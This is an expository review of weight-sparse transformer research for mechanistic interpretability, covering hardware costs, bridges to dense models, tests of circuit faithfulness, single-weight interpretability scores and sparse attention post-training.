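The two are equal when d = 60/989, or about 6%, and below that the slower cores should finish first. In Gao and colleagues' tests, they did so only when less than 1% of the weights were nonzero. The simple calculation leaves out the work of looking up where each weight belongs and collecting the matching activations from scattered places in memory.

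The sparsest models, with about 0.1% of their weights nonzero, are well below either threshold. If the real break-even point is 1% and the time falls in proportion to the number of nonzero weights, the CUDA cores would multiply those matrices about ten times faster than the tensor cores, compared with about 60 times in the ideal case. Even a tenfold saving on the whole computation would leave the sparse model needing 10 to 100 times as much compute as its dense counterpart, if the original estimate is accurate.

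Recent tensor cores can also exploit a more regular pattern, in which at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. This can at most double the speed of the arithmetic, even if many more weights are zero, and Gao and colleagues generally got a smaller speedup.

Training is harder to speed up than running the finished model. It requires gradients even for the weights at zero, and calculating them means multiplying two dense matrices. The optimiser also stores running averages for every weight, and discarding most of these averages made training noticeably worse. Models start out dense and become sparse gradually, so much of the training happens before there are many zeros to skip. Choosing the largest weights also takes significant time, although Gao and colleagues made this much faster by searching for a cut-off value instead of sorting.

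They think these problems are solvable, and they put off most of the engineering so that they could run experiments quickly. They are much less hopeful about matching dense models. Even a chip designed for sparse weights would need space for wiring to send each weight to the right place, so it could fit less arithmetic than a chip built for regular blocks. This argument covers how many useful operations a chip can do per second, but not how many a sparse model needs, which depends on how many nonzero weights it takes to reach a given loss. A model that needed few enough operations could run quickly even on a slower chip.

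### Faster software in 2026

Recent work on *kernels*, the programs that carry out individual operations on a GPU, mostly concerns milder sparsity than Gao and colleagues use. *Accelerating GPU Inference of Large Language Models* (2026) covers models in which about half the weights are zero, in no regular pattern. It reports that no existing kernel for such models could beat dense multiplication, and claims that its method is the first to do so on modern GPUs with high-bandwidth memory. Its largest claimed gains, up to 1.64 times, are over other sparse methods.

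*Heterogeneous Structured Pruning Under Resource Constraints for Hardware-Efficient Large Language Models* (2026) found that, on a small Nvidia Jetson chip, the most fine-grained sparse kernels remained slower than dense ones even after most of the weights were removed. Sparse storage can also take more memory. When half the weights remain, a common format that records each one's position takes 1.5 times as much memory as the full matrix. This overhead would hardly matter if only 0.1% of the weights were nonzero.

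Sparse activations are easier for a GPU to exploit than sparse weights. If a neuron outputs zero on a token, the GPU can skip all the weights leaving that neuron, and those weights can be stored next to each other. Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, use this to speed up models on the H100. They add a mild L1 penalty on MLP activations to the training loss. In their 1.5-billion-parameter model, fewer than 30 of the 5,632 neurons in a layer are active on an average token. The table compares models trained this way with ordinary ones.

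| Parameters | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, sparse | Change in running speed | Change in training speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 40.4% | 40.4% | +17.0% | −1.5% |
| 1 billion | 44.6% | 44.7% | +18.1% | +7.1% |
| 1.5 billion | 46.4% | 46.2% | +18.8% | +11.6% |
| 2 billion | 49.1% | 48.8% | +20.5% | +21.9% |

Models in which over 99% of activations are zero save a modest amount of computing, partly because the GPU still has to do a full dense multiplication to determine which neurons are active, and the attention layers are unchanged. But these models reach almost the same accuracy as ordinary ones with less computing, whereas models with sparse weights need more.

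Cetin and colleagues were trying to save computation, and their experiments don't establish whether the neurons became easier to understand, though Korznikov and colleagues' results suggest they might have. Every active neuron in these models still has a full set of connections, so someone tracing a circuit would have just as many edges to follow from each neuron. Sparse weights reduce that number, but they require more computation than sparse activations.

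### Bridges to a dense model

Even if sparse models cannot match the ability of leading models, they could still help explain dense ones. Gao and colleagues tried this by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with *bridges* that translate between the two models' activations. Each attention block and each MLP block has a bridge before it, with an encoder that turns the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and a decoder that turns them back. A bridge is like a sparse autoencoder whose features are the sparse model's channels.

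Training adds three terms to the usual pretraining loss:

- The translation error, which measures how far the encoder's output is from the sparse model's real activations, and the decoder's from the dense model's.
- The dense-to-sparse error. The computer runs the dense model up to some point, translates its activations and finishes the calculation in the sparse model. This term measures how far the resulting predictions are from the dense model's own.
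- The sparse-to-dense error, which does the same in the other direction.

Ideally, the predictions would stay the same whichever model ran each block. A four-layer model has eight blocks, so there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to assign the blocks to the two models. Gao and colleagues train only on runs that switch models once, which they describe as a first approximation.

The bridges were tested by changing one channel in the sparse model and translating the change into the dense model. Suppose a channel is at 2 in a double-quoted string and −1 in a single-quoted one, so going from double to single quotes changes it by −3. Multiplying the bridge's weights for that channel by this difference, with a correction for the models' different scales, gives the change to add to the dense model's activations. A steering strength between 0 and 1 sets how much of that change to apply.

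In the first test, both models had four layers, and the chosen channel recorded the type of quotation mark. The dense model received a double-quoted string, and its probability of closing the string with a single quotation mark rose steeply as the steering strength increased. The second test used a channel that is strongly negative on lines starting with "if", "while" or "except", which should end in a colon. The dense model received code ending in "return True", which should be followed by a new line. Steering the channel towards its value for "while True" made a colon more likely, but the effect was weaker than in the first test. Gao and colleagues interpret this as a partial edit of what the dense model represents about the line.

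The tests show that a readable channel in the sparse model corresponds to a direction that affects the dense model's output, but not that the dense model computes that direction in the same way. Gao and colleagues also picked both channels by hand and call the work preliminary. A sparse replacement may work differently from its original. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), which makes an existing model's attention sparse, found only limited overlap between the sparse and dense circuits.

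Tokens that are hard for a sparse model are largely hard for a dense one too, and the correlation is about as strong as between two dense models trained from different random starts. This is weak, indirect evidence that sparse and dense models work alike, because some tokens are harder than others for any model, however it works.

Gao and colleagues hope to train a series of sparse models up to GPT-3's capability and look for patterns in their circuits that also appear in leading models. Researchers can already study the current sparse models in this way. In *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) present a public viewer for the MLPs of the Python model, with automatic labels for its neurons and channels, though they warn that it has not been fully validated.

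### Explaining only one kind of behaviour

A bridge doesn't reduce the computing that the sparse model needs, and a sparse model would have to be enormous to match everything a leading model does. Gao and colleagues therefore propose, but have not tried, training a bridged sparse model only on text that involves an important behaviour, such as deception, refusal or pursuing goals. They suggest that the result could contribute to a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

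The saving depends on the behaviour being separable from the model's other abilities. Closing a string needs very little other knowledge, but deceiving someone may require a model of what that person believes and wants. A narrow selection of text could also give a misleading explanation. For example, averaging the opening brackets gives the same answers as tracking the list's depth on short lists, but different answers on much longer ones. Training a sparse model only on short lists would not push it to match the dense model on long ones.

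### Sparse experts

Mixture-of-experts models suit GPUs much better than models with scattered zeros, because each subnetwork, or expert, is a dense block that the chip can use or skip as a whole. Many leading language models already use them. Gao and colleagues would like to combine the two ideas by making the weights inside the experts sparse. They suggest that a model could then have more nonzero weights in total without its computations becoming tangled, since it would use only some of them on each token, but this is also untested.

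Experiments on ordinary mixture-of-experts models somewhat support the idea that dividing a model into experts reduces superposition. In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) trained small models to compress 100 artificial features into 20 numbers and recover them. Models with more experts but the same total number of parameters packed fewer features into each dimension. The dense model's loss was consistently lower, by about 0.03 to 0.08, although the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. The paper's suggestion that such models could be more interpretable without sacrificing performance is therefore a little optimistic.

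In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) tested how well a few neurons in each of 12 full-sized language models could identify the tokens that fit each of 58 concepts, such as parts of speech or features of code. Single neurons did better in the mixture-of-experts models than in the dense ones. OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters on each token, beat a dense model from the same family that uses all 7 billion. Scores were also higher in a model that uses about 6% of its experts at a time than in one that uses 25%.

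Part of this advantage may come from how the models were tested. Herbst and colleagues searched every expert for the best result, and a mixture-of-experts model has many more experts than a dense model has layers. They also tested each expert only on the tokens it received, which the router had already partly sorted. Their F1 score combines the share of positive answers that are correct with the share of real cases found. If 95% of an expert's tokens fitted the concept, answering "yes" every time would score 0.97 without using any neuron. A fairer test would balance the examples within each expert and count the router as part of the explanation. The experts' weights are also dense, so an explanation that listed every connection would still be long.

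## Testing whether sparse circuits and weights mean what they seem to

Gao and colleagues find a circuit by switching off the rest of the model and checking that what remains can still do the task. A circuit can pass this check without working the same way inside the full model. In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a February 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Jacob Drori looked for such differences and found that pruning can produce small, readable and accurate circuits that describe something the model doesn't do.

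### Repeating the experiment on English stories

Drori trained two-layer models on 2 billion tokens of simple English stories, copying Gao and colleagues' training method almost exactly. One model was dense, with 128 residual channels. The other three were sparse, with 1,024 to 4,096 channels, and only between 1 in 64 and 1 in 500 of their weights were nonzero.

He gave the models three tasks. In the pronoun task, the model has to continue a text such as "when leo ran to the beach" with "he" or "she". In the two-name task, it has to complete "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him" or "her", matching the first name. This is a simplified version of *indirect object identification*, a common test case in circuit research. In the question task, it has to end a short sentence with a question mark or a full stop.

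The main result mostly held up. On the pronoun and two-name tasks, the sparse models' circuits had fewer nodes than the dense model's at the same task loss. On the question task, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and by a smaller margin. That task may slightly favour the dense model, because Drori kept only sentences for which the dense model already predicted the right mark. He also didn't match the models on number of nonzero weights, which ranged from 0.5 million to 1.4 million.

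Gao and colleagues found a sixteenfold difference in the number of edges, which may partly reflect unimportant edges in the dense model. A difference in the number of nodes is therefore useful evidence.

The circuits also looked readable. In the question circuit, an attention head reads a value that is positive on question words such as "do" and negative on pronouns such as "you", and it gives more attention to earlier tokens. If the values are 1 and −1, and the head gives 60% of its attention to the earlier word and 40% to the later one, "do you" produces 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and "you do" produces −0.2. The sign therefore separates questions from statements. Drori suspects this account is incomplete, because attention only roughly decreases with position.

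### Where the circuits and the model disagree

Drori had reason to doubt circuits like this because earlier studies had obtained good performance on image tasks from networks with random weights, just by choosing which parts to switch off. If a search can assemble a working circuit from a network that has learned nothing, it might also assemble one that a trained network never uses. This finding differs from the *lottery ticket hypothesis*, although one reader equated the two. That hypothesis holds that a random network contains small subnetworks that can reach full accuracy after training on their own, whereas the image networks performed well while their weights were still random.

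To test the pruning search, Drori changed the pronoun task so that the target was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. "When leo went to the woods, is" makes no sense, so the model had no reason to learn the rule. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05, equivalent to giving the target word a probability of about 95%. The ordinary pronoun task needs only about 10 nodes for a similar loss, but finding an accurate 30-node circuit is still weak evidence that the model uses it. Running the search on several meaningless tasks would give a baseline for judging circuit sizes.

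One of the pronoun circuits misses an important step. In the full model, an attention head attends from the last token back to the name. The circuit contains none of that head's queries or keys, so in the circuit the head attends equally to every token. The circuit still works because the head's values are large on names and almost zero elsewhere. With seven tokens, the head outputs a seventh of the name's value and almost nothing else. Someone who read only the circuit would conclude that the model averages over the sentence, when it selects the name through attention. Mean ablation doesn't rule out this mistake, since freezing the keys at their averages would also give every token the same score.

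Some nodes also function differently in the circuit than in the full model. In a circuit for the two-name task, one node is positive when the first name is female and negative when it is male, and it lowers the score of "him". In the full model, the same node's value at the last token doesn't depend on the first name, so it can't determine the pronoun there. In the question task, one node separates questions from statements in the circuit but not in the full model.

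A third example is less serious. One node is positive on male names in the full model but negative on female names in the circuit. For example, its values in the full model might be 2 on male names and 0 on female names. If pruning removed an input that adds 2 on every name, those values would become 0 and −2. The node's description would change, but its values on male and female names would still differ by 2, so later layers could receive the same information.

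The clearest failure came from changing the prompts slightly. Drori had pruned for the two-name task using only pairs of opposite gender, such as Leo and Mia. On those prompts, the model can choose the right pronoun either by matching the gender of the first name or by reversing the gender of the second. The two rules give different answers for "when leo went to the shop, jose urged", where matching the first name gives "him" and reversing the second gives "her". The sparse model with 3,072 channels gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 89% on opposite-gender prompts and 81% on same-gender ones, so it must mainly have been matching the first name.

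Drori pruned this model 100 times with different random starts, and 77 runs reached his target loss. In many of those runs, pruning found only the rule that reverses the second name's gender, so the circuit gave the correct pronoun almost no probability on same-gender prompts. The model's slightly lower score on these prompts might mean that it also uses this rule, but only weakly. In that case, the circuit would be a real part of the model but a misleading explanation of its answers. Repeated runs with the same settings also gave circuits that behaved very differently on new prompts, which is worrying.

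Adding same-gender prompts to the pruning data would expose the wrong rule here, but someone studying an unfamiliar behaviour may not know which alternatives to include. Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit did better on a similar test, correctly predicting that the full model would fail on long lists. But they chose that circuit for its apparent simplicity and examined it by hand, which they could not do for every circuit in their average.

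### How normalisation helps a small circuit

A pruned circuit can also look stronger than it is because the model normalises the residual stream before predicting a word. Suppose 40 nodes each add 0.1 in the direction that favours the correct word, for a total of 4. If the overall size of the stream is 8, normalisation reduces that signal to 0.5.

Suppose the circuit keeps only four of those nodes. Their signal is 0.4, but pruning has also removed most of the other activity, so the overall size might drop to 0.5. Normalisation divides 0.4 by 0.5, which gives 0.8. The circuit then favours the correct word more strongly than the full model does, with a tenth of the nodes. Normalisation similarly restored the weak, spread-out concepts in SoLU networks.

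Drori checked this explanation by recording the number the full model divided by on each input, then dividing by the same number in the pruned model. In the example, the circuit's signal would then be 0.4/8, or 0.05. As he expected, the circuits needed to reach a given loss became much larger.

Fixing the divisor made circuits from the 3,072-channel model more faithful on same-gender prompts but those from the 1,024-channel model less faithful. Drori had tuned the search settings separately for each model and task, so luck in the tuning might explain the difference. He still thinks fixing the divisor is right in principle, although it clearly doesn't solve the whole problem.

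Gao and colleagues also normalise their models' activations, and they don't describe fixing the divisor during pruning. Mean ablation probably reduces the problem, because the ablated nodes keep their average values and the stream shrinks less. But they also rescale the pruned model's output scores before measuring the loss, which could strengthen a weak signal in much the same way.

### Zero ablation, mean ablation and causal scrubbing

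Drori used zero ablation because it usually gave smaller circuits in his models. This surprised a commenter on his post, who had generally found in their experiments that mean ablation gave smaller ones. Drori later wrote that mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, though the circuits would have had about 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun to a name. Because his use of zero ablation is an important difference from the original method, his examples show what this kind of search can get wrong, but not how often Gao and colleagues' circuits have the same faults.

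Neither choice gives a neutral test. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* argues that the type of ablation determines the task the circuit has to perform. Zero ablation, for example, also requires a circuit to do without any constants the deleted nodes supplied. The paper also tests two well-known circuits more precisely, including one for indirect object identification, and finds them much less faithful than reported. Unfaithful circuits therefore also occur outside weight-sparse training.

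*Causal scrubbing*, the stricter test that Gao and colleagues' circuits do not fully pass, has two requirements:

- If an explanation treats two values of a node as meaning the same thing, exchanging them must not affect performance. Suppose someone claims that a channel's sign records the type of quotation mark and that its exact size is irrelevant. Replacing a value of 3 with a value of 1 from another double-quoted string should then make no difference.
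- If an explanation treats a node as irrelevant, one must be able to replace its value with any value it takes on other text.

Gao and colleagues found that circuits for some tasks meet the first requirement, but their experiment with two-valued switches showed that many don't. In early tests, the second requirement alone was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation. Gao and colleagues think some version of causal scrubbing will eventually be necessary for full confidence, while Drori suspects the current version may be too strict. Even causal scrubbing can miss errors if researchers look only at the average loss, because replacements can raise the loss on some inputs and lower it on others, and these changes can cancel out.

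Gao and colleagues nevertheless argue that mean ablation loses less than its critics fear. They respond to three criticisms of it from the original causal scrubbing proposal.

The first concern is that setting nodes to their average values can put the model into a state it never normally reaches. The researchers reply that this matters only if the circuit depends on the supposedly irrelevant nodes, in which case the unusual state should usually hurt performance. The second concern is that ablation can change measured performance unpredictably. They expect this to add noise and make the models look less interpretable on average, so it shouldn't exaggerate their results. The third concern is that freezing a node removes variation that the model needs. They rely on the reverse test, deleting only the circuit, to reduce that risk.

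These replies would be fairly convincing if the nodes had been chosen without looking at the result. But the pruning algorithm chooses nodes to reduce the task loss, and Gao and colleagues run it many times per task to find good settings. Such a search can find unusual combinations in which ablation helps, even if ablation does harm in most. The reverse test is also inconclusive, since the nodes might do a different job in the full model.

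### Letting an adversary choose what to ablate

Another commenter on Drori's post had seen similar problems while working on *parameter decomposition*, which splits a network's weights into simpler parts. The commenter wrote that in a large network, one can get almost any result with very few nodes by deleting important nodes whose effects cancel each other.

Suppose three nodes outside a circuit add 4, −3 and −1 to the score of the correct word. Deleting all three leaves the score unchanged, so they look irrelevant, even though deleting only the first lowers it by 4. Drori and Gao et al. both ablate everything outside the circuit at once, which would not reveal this kind of cancellation.

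The commenter suggests deleting random subsets of the nodes left out of the circuit, or letting an adversary choose the most damaging subset. In the adversarial version, the researcher picks the nodes to keep, and an optimiser then uses gradients to choose which of the others to switch off to maximise the loss. A good circuit has to keep working under every choice the optimiser finds, including those that leave most of the network running. The commenter says this also removes the need to fix the normalisation, presumably because a circuit can no longer depend on the rest of the stream being removed.

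An adversary with too much freedom could make even a faithful circuit fail by exploiting random noise in the nodes left out of it. The commenter's group therefore makes the adversary choose one set of ablations for a whole batch of inputs, so it can't tailor them to each input. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* uses an adversarial method to decompose the weights of a small language model.

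This resembles the pessimal ablation that Gross and colleagues use in their proofs, where everything left out does as much damage as possible. An adversarial test is weaker than a proof because it covers only the cases its search finds, not every possible case, but it is easier to run on networks too large for proofs.

Drori attributes his results to the pruning method and says they have little bearing on whether sparse training is promising. That is fair, but most of the evidence that sparse models have smaller circuits comes from pruning. He proposes finding a good measure of faithfulness, changing the pruning algorithm to satisfy it, and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits. It isn't obvious how the comparison would change, because Drori's sparse models have 8 to 32 times as many channels as his dense one, which gives the search more nodes to choose from, but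 those nodes have far fewer connections.

Faithfulness is also hard to measure well. Drori tried ablating each node separately, ranking the nodes by how much the task loss rose, and counting how many of the top 20 were in the circuit. Every circuit he examined scored poorly. However, the missing nodes were often active on almost all inputs and had no apparent meaning. He suspects that they mostly keep other activations in their usual range, as a constant would, so leaving them out may not make an explanation wrong.

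### Testing one weight at a time

Testing the full model's weights directly avoids the pruning problem. In *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (July 2026), Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim ask whether a short description can predict where in ordinary text a single nonzero weight matters. They test Gao and colleagues' sparse Python model, a sparse and a dense model from Drori's study, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense language model.

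The researchers set each weight to zero in turn, run the model on a large sample of text and record where its predictions change most. They give these places to a language model, which writes 100 short programs for each weight. Each program uses a token and up to eight tokens on either side to predict whether the weight matters there. One program for a weight in the Python model checks whether the token is "import" or "from".

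To score a program, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim switch the weight off everywhere and then restore it only where the program says it matters. The *recovery* score is the share of the damage that this repairs:

recovery = 1 − (loss after restoring − normal loss) / (loss without the weight − normal loss)

The *inverse* score uses the same formula but restores the weight only where, according to the program, it doesn't matter. A good description has a high recovery score and a low inverse score.

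Suppose the normal loss is 2.3400 and removing the weight raises it to 2.3410, so the total damage is 0.0010. Restoring the weight in the described places lowers the loss to 2.3401, which gives a recovery of 1 − 0.0001/0.0010 = 0.9. Restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss only to 2.3408, which gives an inverse of 1 − 0.0008/0.0010 = 0.2. The two scores don't have to add up to 1, because a change at one token can affect predictions at later ones.

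The final score is the smaller of recovery and (1 − inverse), here 0.8. A weight counts as interpretable if this score is at least 0.75 and the description covers no more than half the text. Without the limit on coverage, a description that restored the weight almost everywhere could score well. A program that picked 40% of tokens at random would repair about 40% of the damage and its inverse would repair the other 60%, so it would score about 0.4.

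Choosing the best of 100 programs makes lucky scores likely, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim test each chosen program on text that the language model hasn't seen, then repeat the scoring on ten separate samples. Their robust rate counts a weight only if its score passes the threshold and is reliably above what an uninterpretable weight would get.

| Model | Weights | Robustly interpretable |
|---|---|---|
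| Gao and colleagues' Python model | Sparse | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse story model | Sparse | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense story model | Dense | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | Dense | 0.4% |

The two story models are the fairest comparison because they have the same basic design and training text. The share of interpretable weights is more than six times as large in the sparse model as in the other.

The study's conference abstract gives higher figures, 17% to 35% for sparse models and 5% to 9% for dense ones, because they include any weight whose description passes on a single sample of unseen text. Some descriptions near the threshold pass by luck, and requiring consistent results roughly halves the sparse figures but cuts the dense figures by more than four-fifths. About 85% to 90% of the variation in scores in the sparse models reflects lasting differences between weights, compared with 47% in Pythia.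 Another version of the abstract gives 12% to 31% for sparse models, which is also above the rates that require consistent results.

The comparison between the tested models is more reliable than the percentages. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim repeated the study with four language models writing the descriptions. The rates differed by up to about 30 percentage points, with higher rates when stronger models wrote the descriptions, but the four tested models stayed in the same order.

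Part of the advantage of sparse models is that their individual weights have larger effects. Removing the weight for "import" and "from" raises the Python model's loss by 0.00042, while the examples from the dense models have effects of 0.00006 and 0.00003. Most of the weights with larger effects in the sparse models are interpretable. Dense models spread their work over so many weights that few have a large effect, and small effects are easily lost in noise. A low interpretability score for a weight in a dense model therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the weight has no clear role.

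The test can also reveal detail that a neuron's label omits. One neuron in Drori's sparse model fires on verbs such as "said" and "whispered", so it looks like a speech detector. It has 86 nonzero incoming weights, and 66 of them have effects too small to measure. Of the other 20, six respond to speech verbs, three suppress the neuron on verbs such as "thought", one responds to "would" and "could", seven respond to punctuation, and three have narrower roles. Some of these descriptions fail the threshold on their own, so the grouping is partly a judgement. But "fires on speech verbs" clearly leaves out much of what determines when the neuron fires.

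### The weights without a description

Between 85% and 90% of the sparse models' nonzero weights fail the robust test. Some of these weights may do almost nothing. Gao and colleagues suspect that their minimum of four nonzero weights per neuron kept some useless neurons alive. But weights with negligible individual effects could still matter together. If a million weights each reduced the loss by 0.000001 and their effects added up, removing all of them would raise the loss by 1. Deleting the apparently useless weights as a group would be a good way to check this.

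Other weights may have a clear role that the short programs can't express. One weight in the string-closing circuit stops the model from predicting a closing quotation mark too early. When programs could use only the current token, the best one scored −0.98, because a quotation mark alone doesn't show whether it opens or closes a string. When they could also use the previous eight tokens, the score rose to 0.83. A weight that depends on something much earlier, or on whether a phrase refers to a person, would still fail the test, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim regard their rates as a lower bound. Some weights may instead have several unrelated uses that no short description would cover, and the test doesn't distinguish these from weights whose role is clear but hard to express.

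Even the string-closing neurons in the clearest circuit Gao and colleagues found have incoming weights that score 0.00 and 0.34. A circuit explanation can be correct about the edges it uses and still leave other edges on the same neurons unexplained.

Leo Gao argues in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that sparse weights are a straightforward way to ensure few interactions and no *interference weights*, which are connections that have no useful function and appear because concepts share the same space. Sparse weights limit the number of connections, but the single-weight results don't establish that every remaining connection is useful. If neurons still represent several concepts, a connection between them can mix unrelated links between concepts.

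Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim suggest that the great majority of a sparse model's parameters have explanations if one includes the weights at zero. That is true but not very informative, because if 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, 99.9% of the weights need no explanation even when nobody understands any of the rest. Someone trying to understand the model still has to explain the nonzero weights.

The descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, not what it contributes to the computation. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested them on new text of the same general kind, so the descriptions might fail on unusual text, as Drori's circuits did on pairs of names of the same gender.

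One proposal is to use the share of interpretable weights as a training target. That share could rise without the existing weights becoming any easier to interpret, because a network could add many minor weights that each respond to one common word.

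## Making attention sparse after pretraining

Training a sparse model from scratch takes a lot of computing, so an attractive alternative is to train a finished dense model further under a penalty, which takes less. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues do this to the attention heads of models with up to 7 billion parameters. They use the limit form of the trade-off, so training removes attention links only while the loss stays near a chosen value. This comes closer to requiring a simpler network at the same performance than the penalties on trees, neurons or weights do.

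A *link* here is one attention head's connection from a token to itself or to an earlier token in a particular text. An edge in Gao and colleagues' circuits is instead a weight, which stays the same for every text. In a text of 64 tokens, each head has 64 × 65 / 2 = 2,080 possible links.

### A gate on every link

Ordinary attention never gives a token a share of exactly zero, so every earlier token contributes at least a little. Draye and colleagues add a gate to each link that is either open or shut. The chance that it is open is

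P(open) = sigmoid(query · key)

where query · key is the same match score that attention already uses. Suppose three earlier tokens have scores of 4, 0 and −4. Their gates open with probabilities of about 98%, 50% and 2%, so the expected number of open links is 0.98 + 0.50 + 0.02 = 1.5. If only the first gate opens, the head passes on the first token's value, scaled by its usual share of the attention, and nothing from the other two. If all three stay shut, the head adds nothing.

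The expected number of open links changes smoothly with the scores, so gradient descent can reduce it directly. The prediction loss is harder to reduce this way because it depends on gates that jump between 0 and 1. During training, each gate opens if its score plus random noise is positive. The gradient calculation replaces the jump with a smooth slope, so gradient descent can still adjust each score according to how useful its link was.

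Louizos and colleagues gave each weight a gate that stays the same for every input, whereas Draye and colleagues use gates that depend on the tokens, so a head can link two words in one sentence and do nothing in the next. Draye and colleagues reject top-k partly because it would remove this flexibility by giving every token the same number of links. They also say that imposing top-k on a pretrained model breaks its performance immediately, whereas their models recovered from the random gates within a small number of steps.

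### A penalty that adjusts itself

To hold the loss at its limit, training minimises loss + w × expected open links and keeps changing the weight w. If the loss is under the limit, w rises and training shuts more links. If the loss is over the limit, w falls and links can reopen. (Draye and colleagues put their multiplier on the loss instead of the links, so their λ is 1/w and moves the opposite way.)

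Lei, Schölkopf and Posner (2024), in *SPARTAN*, used the same scheme in an earlier model. Their update is essentially

new w = old w × exp(−s × (loss − limit))

where s sets the speed of adjustment. The table shows four steps with invented numbers, a limit of 3.50 and s = 10.

| Step | Loss | Distance from limit | w before | w after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.48 | 0.02 under | 0.0100 | 0.0122 |
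| 2 | 3.49 | 0.01 under | 0.0122 | 0.0135 |
| 3 | 3.52 | 0.02 over | 0.0135 | 0.0111 |
| 4 | 3.50 | 0 | 0.0111 | 0.0111 |

After step 2, shutting a link is worthwhile if it raises the loss by less than 0.0135. After step 3, the threshold falls to 0.0111.

This removes the laborious search for a suitable penalty that Ramirez and colleagues describe. Lei and colleagues found a fixed penalty hard to set because too strong a penalty shut every link. In Draye and colleagues' largest run, the loss stayed at the limit while the penalty slowly strengthened. When the loss spiked about a quarter of the way through, the penalty weakened automatically and the model recovered. Someone still has to choose the limit, and a looser one shortens training but may reduce performance.

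### SPARTAN and the links that should be there

SPARTAN is a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will change. Each of its tokens represents one object, such as the ball or a paddle in the game Pong. In a simulation, the researchers know which objects affect each other at each moment, so they can check whether the network's links are correct. Very few other tests of sparse training allow this check.

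The table compares SPARTAN with an ordinary transformer. "Wrong links" is the average number of links one would have to add or remove to match the reference. For the ordinary transformer, Lei and colleagues counted any attention above a threshold as a link and picked the threshold that gave it the best score.

| Setting | Prediction error, ordinary | Prediction error, SPARTAN | Wrong links, ordinary | Wrong links, SPARTAN |
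|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 8.83 | 8.60 | 6.37 | 1.51 |
| Simulated balls, ladders and cannons | 265.5 | 246.6 | 6.29 | 1.17 |
| Real traffic | 0.51 | 0.52 | 10.6 | 6.84 |

SPARTAN predicted about as well as the ordinary transformer, or better, and its links were much closer to the true links in the two simulations. Removing objects that should have had no influence also changed its predictions much less. The traffic result is weaker evidence because people supplied the reference links, and Lei and colleagues call those labels subjective.

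The results may not carry over to language models, because SPARTAN depends on receiving a scene already divided into objects, which Lei and colleagues list as a limitation. A link from the ball to the paddle therefore has an obvious meaning. In a language model, the residual stream at the word "ball" soon contains information from many other words, and a link from that position could carry any of it.

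SPARTAN's penalty counts paths through all the layers, whereas Draye and colleagues add up the links in each layer. Lei and colleagues count paths because information can travel from A to C through B without a direct link between A and C. Suppose three tokens send information to a fourth in one layer, and the fourth sends it on to three others in the next. These six links create nine paths from the first three tokens to the last three. The simpler penalty counts only the six links, although someone tracing the influence of each token may have to consider all nine paths.

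### How many links were left

Draye and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and OLMo-7B, an openly released language model. They retrained all of GPT-2's weights, but for OLMo they learned only a limited adjustment to the weights, which takes fewer computing resources. They also trained each sparse model to keep its predictions close to the original's.

| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
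|---|---|---|
| Length of training texts | 64 tokens | 512 tokens |
| Original loss | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Loss limit | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Links left open | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Training time on one H100 chip | 7 days | 14 days |

Both models finished within 0.01 of their limits. Two weeks on a single chip is very little compute for a 7-billion-parameter model, and nobody has trained a weight-sparse model of comparable ability. But the sparse models do not run faster. The computer has to calculate each gate to determine whether it is shut, which makes attention slightly slower than in the best ordinary code.

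The models have very different numbers of links left, even though the two percentages look similar. If the percentages count only links to the same or earlier tokens, each GPT-2 head keeps about five of its 2,080 possible links on a 64-token text, and about 10 links arrive at each token across all 144 heads. OLMo has 1,024 heads and processes longer texts, and nearly 1,200 links still arrive at each token, which is far fewer than before but too many for a person to read.

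The claim that the models kept their original loss is also slightly overstated. The allowed loss increases of 0.02 and 0.04 lower the geometric mean probability of the correct token by about 2% and 4%. The performance lost to sparsity could be greater for GPT-2, because the sparse model had roughly 20 billion tokens of further training on short texts, while the original had none. An ordinary GPT-2 with the same extra training might have reached a loss below 3.48. Zhang's pruning study included such a control, and it changed the interpretation of the results.

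### Circuits for copying, names and years

Draye and colleagues used activation patching on pairs of prompts to see whether fewer links give smaller circuits. In one task, the model reads "The demonstrations lasted from the year 1363 to 13" and should continue with a number above 63. The paired prompt changes 1363 to 1301, which changes the acceptable answers. They patched one head or link at a time and ranked each by how much patching it reduced the model's preference for the right answer. They then kept the highest-ranked ones and froze the others. The circuit is the smallest such set that preserves 90% of the preference.

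To copy a sequence of letters, the original GPT-2 needed 61 heads and the sparse one needed 9. The sparse model's heads also had clearer patterns, with each token attending to one earlier token a fixed distance back. Draye and colleagues then tested two harder tasks in GPT-2, comparing years and identifying a person's name, and two in OLMo, a longer version of the name task and completing a program's documentation. On these four tasks, the sparse models' circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links.

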